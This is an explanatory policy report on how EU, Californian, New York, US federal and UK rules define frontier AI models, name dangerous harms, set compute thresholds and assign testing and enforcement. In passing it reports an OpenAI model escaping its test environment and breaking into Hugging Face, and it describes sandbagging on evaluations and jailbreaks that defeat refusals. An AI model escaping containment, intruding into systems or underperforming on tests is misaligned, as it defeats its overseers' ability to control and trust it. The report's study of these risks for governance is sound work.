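# Who Defines and Evaluates Dangerous Capabilities in Frontier AI Regulation: the EU, the US and the UK

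## Background: from a named harm to a decision about a model

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, government orders and company commitments that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering scientific questions or operating other software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The European Union regulates these models under its AI Act of 2024. In the United States, California enacted a statute on them, SB 53, in 2025, and the federal government acts mainly through an executive order of June 2026. The United Kingdom relies on tests that developers agree to.

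The word "frontier" is awkward to put into a law because the frontier moves with every strong release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the best existing models, and that also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper includes capability in the definition because a more capable model offers more ways to do harm, and novelty because researchers understand a novel model less well.

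### Six decisions

Between a worry about some harm and an actual restriction on a model lie six decisions:

1. Which models do the rules cover?
2. Which harms count?
3. What level of capability is too much?
4. Who tests the model?
5. Who judges the result?
6. Who can compel a response?

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that may help someone with a grievance and no training in hacking to attack a power grid.

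Somebody has to decide whether the rules apply to this model. Several laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also bring a model under the rules by its own decision. Compute is convenient because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. But it only measures the computation used in training, and the grid operator cares about what the model can do. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, designates a model because of its hacking capability, and the order gives no compute figure.

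The rules must also name an attack on a grid among the harms they cover, as they do in the EU. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the safety chapter of a voluntary code through which developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its definition of cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure and "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which describes the novice's case almost exactly. An ability that could cause or enable severe harm of this sort is a dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine families of these capabilities, and a grid attack would draw on at least two: cyber-offence, which covers finding weaknesses, exploiting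 them and evading detection, and long-horizon planning.

The usual yardstick is uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available means. "Any help at all" would be too low a threshold, because a textbook on electrical engineering also helps a saboteur a little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as a comparison between people who have the model and people who have a baseline, such as the internet without AI. In an invented example, if 5 of 100 novices reached the controls of a mock substation with a search engine and 20 of 100 did so with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points, or a fourfold increase, and someone would still have to decide whether that is too much.

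The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show, and partly because different research communities use it for different questions.

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which extra safeguards, a delay or a restriction should follow. Developers write their own thresholds into documents called safety frameworks. Bengio and Clare's team counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

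The next step is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do in a dangerous domain when the tester tries hard to get a result, rather than what customers usually do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run something close to the power-grid case. Its "Cooling Tower" range is a simulated network for practising attacks, focused on operational technology, the industrial control equipment that The Decoder places in power plants and factories. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial controls. The following month, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026)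 that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The model acted alone in both tests, so neither measured how much it would help a novice. A model that fails alone could still help a novice get past the step where novices give up.

Deciding whether a measured result, such as three successes in ten attempts, crosses the threshold is a judgement, which someone other than the tester may make. Signatories of the EU code decide whether a risk is acceptable using criteria they define themselves, and they send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The NSA's director decides on the US designation after consulting other officials. AISI reports its findings and leaves the release decision to the developer.

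The remaining power is to require a safeguard, delay a release or pull a model already on the market. Developers can do this with the models they host, but governments need legal authority. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on an information site about the AI Act. AISI has no such powers. If it found that a model would help a novice black out a city, it could tell the developer and warn its own government but could not stop the release.

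### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Risk concerns the world outside the model, and *Article 3* of the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A model might be able to disable a substation but refuse every request to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a successful demonstration does not establish when the system would attempt the task, how often it would succeed, or whether the setting in which people use it would allow the harm to occur.

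Researchers can measure propensities separately from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. None of the four is a dangerous trait, so the result supports the method more than any conclusion about attacks on infrastructure.

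How much propensity matters depends on where the harmful intention comes from. In the power-grid case it comes from the novice, so the model's tendencies matter mainly in whether it refuses, and users can sometimes get round a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. If the worry is that a model might attack a grid when nobody asked it to, its propensities are central. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what people intend.

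The EU code appears broader than the NSA's benchmark, which covers only cyber capability. Under the code, developers consider a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances", which include the tools and physical systems it can access.

Even capability is hard to establish from a test score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display, and testers can observe only performance. A model may do badly because it had too little computing time or poor tools. AISI, for instance, limits one set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the results understate what they can do. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects a test, which researchers call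 sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, rank evaluations that remain reliable when models do this among the most urgent research needs.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's ranges are small networks without active defenders, the attacker starts with access, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Testing a model also doesn't measure how many people want to attack a real grid and can get hold of the model, which determines the likelihood of an attack, or how fast the operator can restore power, which determines its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how far capability assessments can support decisions about risk. The case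 for using them anyway is mostly practical, because testers can examine capabilities before release, while blackouts only provide data afterwards.

### Why "high-risk" means something else in the EU

The AI Act calls an AI system "high-risk" when people use it for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or policing. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, discusses systems that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it has no dangerous capabilities. A frontier model's ability to break into control systems does not make it high-risk, because the Act deals with such abilities under "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Shevlane and colleagues drew the same contrast while the Act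 was still a draft, on the grounds that a sufficiently dangerous model could do damage even in a setting that looks harmless.

Both sets of duties can apply to one product. For example, an employer might screen job candidates with an AI agent, a model that an operator has set up to carry out tasks on its own. According to guidance from the European Commission, the high-risk duties follow from the agent's intended use. The systemic-risk duties apply to the underlying model, and its level of autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it is classed as posing systemic risk. The two sets of duties also have different timetables. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deferred the dates for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers.

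In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for harms that arise as AI changes institutions and behaviour, such as disruption of the labour market, and they point out that the EU uses the term differently. The six decisions concern dangerous capability, and therefore systemic risk in the EU's sense. The rules for hiring software and credit scoring are a separate subject.

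### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary commitments

A statute binds developers because a legislature passed it and regulators or courts can enforce it, but it may still leave developers a great deal to decide. Under California's SB 53, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. In the power-grid case, a statute of this type would require the developer to publish its approach and make the developer answerable for it, without itself stating how much help to a novice is too much.

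An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the NSA's classified test and a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. Under the order, the scheme cannot be interpreted as authorising a compulsory licence.

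Some federal actions are not voluntary for developers, however. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objecting that a developer can refuse access but not the designation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much more forceful intervention than the order's access scheme.

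A developer can withdraw from a voluntary commitment, though doing so may harm its reputation. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, as did government testing in the UK, where the AI Security Institute (AISI) works by agreement with companies. In May 2026, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities. The EU code falls between a voluntary commitment and a legal requirement. A developer may decline to sign it and demonstrate compliance another way, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not it signs.

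### The bodies involved

| Body | Part in the six decisions | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | Supervises general-purpose models; can demand information and access, and act against a model | EU statute |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Independent experts who can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk | EU statute |
| AI Security Institute, AISI (UK) | Tests frontier models and reports the results | Agreements with developers |
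| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Tests models for the federal government | Agreements with developers |
| National Security Agency (US) | Assesses hacking capability in secret; its director designates covered frontier models | Executive order |
| California authorities | Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General enforces SB 53 | State statute |
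| New York authorities | Oversight falls to an office in the Department of Financial Services, enforcement to the Attorney General | State statute |
| Developers | Set capability thresholds, test their own models and decide on release | Control of the model, within the applicable law |
| Independent evaluators | Test models from outside both the company and the government | Contracts or access agreements; the EU code generally requires signatories to use them |

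## Which AI models the rules cover

The EU, California and New York all start from training compute, which a developer can estimate before the model exists. They set different thresholds, and only the EU gives a regulator a ready way to reclassify a model that the threshold puts in the wrong group. The UK has no legal threshold.

### The European Union

The AI Act sets two thresholds, and only the upper one concerns dangerous capabilities. The lower one determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation.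 The figure is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech or only models the weather is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of models above the lower threshold must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model, but they do not have to test whether it can help with a cyberattack unless it also passes the upper threshold.

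That duty applies to models in the systemic-risk class. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard therefore rises whenever the best models improve, and the Commission confirms that it has no fixed level in mind.

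A developer could hardly apply such a definition to a model still in training. It may be difficult even after training, because people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market, as *Recital 111* of the Act notes (in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy). The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP relies on a figure that developers can calculate.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the developer learns that it will. In practice, the developer should learn this before the model meets the condition. Developers allocate chips months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. They report the figure to two significant digits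 and explain how they reached it. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could in good faith estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose true total is 1.17 × 10²⁵. It would then have to keep monitoring its use of compute and notify the Commission once it learned that the total would exceed the threshold.

A developer whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Its most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which it can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. This should get easier for models just over the threshold as the most advanced models improve. Pointing to safeguards does not work, because in the European Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The developer's duties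 continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the developer, though the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that its developer failed to report, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, so a model could be designated mainly because many firms depend on it. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons.

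### Which models are on the EU's list

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's public statements in 2026 give little indication of which models are on the list. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025, but it names no model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September 2026 the Commission would not discuss which model versions were available in the EU.

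The AI Office seems to have a working list of systemic-risk models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of these models received extra questions, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which models developers have notified, whether any developer has won a rebuttal, or whether the Commission has ever designated a model below the compute threshold. The last of these matters most because designation is how the EU can cover models that the threshold misses.

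### Unreleased, foreign and modified models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Zhang Ying argues in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, that the exclusion leaves room to dispute whether the EU's duties apply to a model like this one, which was still under internal testing.

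The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. It treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as a single model whose lifecycle begins when that run starts. On this reading, the duties extend to an experimental version of a model already on sale. It is less clear whether they cover an experimental model from a new run. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, but a laboratory test would not normally meet this condition. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

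The rules apply wherever the developer is based, so an American company whose model reaches EU customers through an app or a cloud service has the same duties as a French one. If the company clearly excludes the EU from distribution, the duties pass to a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

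The European Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large. Removing an open model's refusals with a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would take far less compute, even though it could greatly affect public safety.

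### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on models above it, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order, which removed both thresholds, and his own order relies on a classified test instead.

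California's SB 53 keeps the same threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer", so the status can begin long before release.

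A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. The law requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model and to report serious incidents, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework. A start-up with little revenue would therefore have fewer duties, even if it had raised billions and built one of the world's strongest models. The EU's classification does not depend on revenue.

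The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost above 100 million dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 adopted California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and 500 million dollars in revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

No UK statute defines a frontier model or requires developers to submit one for testing, so a developer without an agreement with AISI faces no UK screening, however capable its model is.

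### A worked example

Developers often estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

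Take a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 3 × 10¹³ training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Some large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, P should count only the active parameters, because the rest do no arithmetic. If this model had 10¹² parameters in all, a developer who used the total would get 1.8 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed California's threshold.

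The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed in use. 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would take about 84 days to do the computation in our example.

At 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP the developer must notify the European Commission, but SB 53 does not apply. Suppose the developer then uses another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. Under SB 53, the total must include "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The total is therefore 1.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the model a frontier model in California too. If the developer planned the extra training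 from the start, it was probably a frontier developer from the first day of the run.

The margin is thin, however. If the true total were 14 per cent lower, the model would be back below the line, and SB 53's definition sets out neither a method of estimation nor a tolerance for error. The Commission's guidelines are more specific about what belongs in the total:

| Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ | Need not count |
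|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
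| | Failed experiments whose only product is what the staff learned |

### How many models each line catches

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, looked for candidates above 10²⁵ FLOP partly by searching leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to exceed that threshold. The law uses compute to estimate capability, and this search did the reverse.

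Epoch AI estimates used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) show that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and 2 with more than 10²⁶. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives older estimates of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.5. Both were leading models in their day and would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

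These counts are now well out of date. Average training compute for frontier models had been growing by a factor of four to five a year, and at that rate a developer's largest model would go from the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ to California's of 10²⁶ in 17 to 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* extrapolates from such trends and forecasts a median of 165 released models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. In April 2025, about one in fifteen of the models above 10²⁵ were also above 10²⁶. On the median forecasts, almost half would be by the end of 2028, and 81 models probably could not all be at the frontier.

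### The debate over compute thresholds

The arguments for using compute are mainly administrative. It is known in advance, and De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that it is measurable and tied to expensive hardware. Compute also gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks.

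California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and to be able to shut a model down. As De Mooy notes, it too used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it added a training cost of more than 100 million dollars. Newsom warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in a high-risk setting.

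A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but different duties. It mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so the crude threshold does less harm when it covers companies it shouldn't. It is still as much of a problem as before when the threshold misses models it should cover.

Newsom's point about specialised models is strong, and lowering the compute threshold would not address it. Both the AI Act and SB 53 cover only models with general abilities, so a program that only designs proteins would fall outside both laws however much compute was used to train it. The compute threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 was meant to address this problem, and neither law has an equivalent.

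Efficiency gains also weaken compute thresholds, but more slowly. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a model that would have needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs 9 × 10²⁴ and falls below the EU's threshold with the same abilities. *Data-Centric AI Governance*, which calls the 10²⁶ figure arbitrary, cites a method called Pixelfly that cut the size of several models by 68 per cent on average without hurting their performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. This shows that compute can fall without performance falling, but image recognition is very different from hacking or biology, so the result doesn't show how quickly this happens for dangerous capabilities.

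Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, is probably the more serious gap. The European Commission does not count the large model's training toward the small model's total, so a developer could train a large model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and release only a small one whose own count is 2 × 10²⁴. The small model would be well below the 10²⁵ threshold even if it had much of the large model's skill. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than 5 million dollars.

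SB 53 adds the operations used in later training to the total, but De Mooy objects that some post-training uses very little computation and still changes what a model can do. If the developer in the worked example had used 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning instead of 8 × 10²⁵, the total would have risen by less than 3 per cent, whether the model had learned to write better poetry or to break into control systems. Neither total includes the computation a model uses while working on a user's task, although more of that can also improve results.

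A fixed compute threshold therefore includes models that are no longer near the frontier as training budgets grow, and excludes models that are near it as methods improve. The AI Act addresses both errors by letting developers rebut the presumption and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. SB 53's definition has neither remedy, so its coverage can change only when somebody changes the definition. On paper the European design is clearly better, but how much better depends on whether the Commission notices models that developers have kept just under the threshold and is willing to designate them.

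De Mooy recommends using any such trigger as an administrative screen, alongside dangerous-capability evaluations and checks for significant changes after training. That seems the right role for compute, which can help a regulator decide which models to examine first but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists the 10²⁵ threshold as "currently under review". Raising it would exempt the older and weaker models, but it would also leave more of the efficient ones for the Commission to find and designate individually.

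## Which harms the rules name

The EU defines harms broadly and leaves each developer to work out part of the list. California has a closed list with numerical thresholds, which New York has copied. The UK has no legal definition, only AISI's research priorities. The US order of June 2026 covers only hacking.

### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3 of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the firms that build the model into products. The definition sets no minimum for deaths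 or monetary damage.

The words "specific to" narrow the definition of systemic risk. If old, weak models can write spam as well as the newest ones, then on a strict reading spam is not a systemic risk, however much of it people receive. The same reading would exclude a lot of biased output, since weak models produce that too.

Yet the European Commission's edition of *Recital 110* lists harmful bias and discrimination, along with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It describes these only as examples. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but creates no duties, so a developer that left bias out could point to the narrower wording of the article.

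The EU code turns the definition into a procedure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop a weapon, or by making the weapon much more damaging.
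- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to strategically distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They compile a list of candidates from the five areas in Article 3 (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). The code's examples include public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories must consider what they know from incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. They then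 check each candidate against the three conditions in Article 3 and consider features such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it.

Two developers with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether to list the risk that their models deepen depression among people who talk to them for hours a day. Public mental health is one of the code's examples, and the risk grows with the number of users. But weaker chatbots may have the same effect, in which case the risk isn't specific to frontier capabilities.

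### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk". In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large loss. The work can be developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to property or loss of it. Fifty casualties are not enough, and 51 are. The loss must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

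- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's cyberattack item applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A novice who uses a model as a tutor and then attacks a power grid himself fits the EU's definition of cyber offence but is probably outside SB 53's, because a human is in charge. If he types one instruction and the model does everything else unsupervised, SB 53's definition probably also applies. SB 53 expressly covers help to a human attacker only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

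A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, or from harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

The exclusion for public information works like a legal test of uplift, since it compares the model with what people could find without it. Other foundation models don't count as public sources, so a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects steps from forty scientific papers and corrects a user's mistakes. Every fact may be public, but someone would have to decide whether they were public in a "substantially similar form".

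Some of SB 53's wording came out of bargaining. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or one billion dollars in damage. By September 2025 the threshold had fallen to 50 people, which widened the definition, but other changes narrowed it. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), amendments added the exclusions for public information, share prices and federal activity to address opponents' concerns. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". As a result, SB 53 covers a dangerous capability only if it might lead to a mass-casualty or billion-dollar event.

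### New York before and after the amendments

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, used the term "critical harm" instead. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least one billion dollars in "damages to rights in money or property". The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Aiding such a crime also counted.

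If a person's actions linked the model to the harm, the developer's activities counted as the cause only under three further conditions. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and it had to be the case that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

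New York's RAISE Act now defines catastrophic risk in the same terms as California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise took most of its definitions from California. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026).

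Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an amended act that concentrates on transparency and reporting and does not restrict deployment. The amendments made the act lighter overall but widened its definition of harm in some respects. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 51, added evading control to the listed events, and removed the three conditions for human misuse. They also narrowed the definition by requiring the loss to come from a single incident and by listing far fewer crimes. Under the 2025 text, arson by an unsupervised model could have been a critical harm if it destroyed a billion dollars of property. Arson is not on the new list, so it would now count only if the model had also carried out a cyberattack or evaded someone's control.

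| Element | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 | New York's bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "Significant impact" on the EU market | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages |
| Single incident? | Not required | Required | Not required |
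| Kind of event | Any, if the risk is specific to frontier capabilities and can spread at scale | CBRN weapon, unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, evasion of control | CBRN weapon, or unsupervised conduct that would be one of a broad range of crimes |
| Link to the developer | The risk comes from the model's capabilities | Developer's work "materially contributes" | "Caused or materially enabled", with three more conditions if a human intervenes |
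| Express exclusions | None in the definition | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software, lost share value | None in the definition |

### The UK's research areas

In the UK, AISI decides which harms to study. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skill that people could also use to do harm
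- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, which covers systems that escalate out of control or take harmful action without meaningful oversight
- societal resilience, which covers risks from wide use of AI across the economy and society
- human influence, which covers manipulation, persuasion and deception

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses areas, it considers whether the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced models make it worse, and whether a government-backed research body is well placed to work on solutions. It can change the list without a vote in Parliament, and its agenda mentions child sexual abuse material as a possible addition. The examples on AISI's *About* page already differ slightly from that list. They include alignment and control but leave out criminal misuse and dual-use science, although the page does not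 present them as a complete list.

None of these areas has legal force. Partly for this reason, AISI can study harms far below California's thresholds. Its criminal-misuse tests include a request for advice on embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing, a crime that would rarely reach California's billion-dollar damage threshold. But the public cannot see everything AISI counts as a risk. For example, the agenda gives no details of AISI's work on dual-use science, which would cover help with a pathogen.

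### Four cases

The differences are easier to see when each definition is applied to the same four events. In the first, a model gives a user expert-level help with turning a pathogen into a weapon. In the second, a cyberattack costs two billion dollars. In the third, someone uses a model to manipulate millions of voters before an election. In the fourth, a model escapes its developer's control during a test but, unlike the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, does nothing afterwards and harms nobody.

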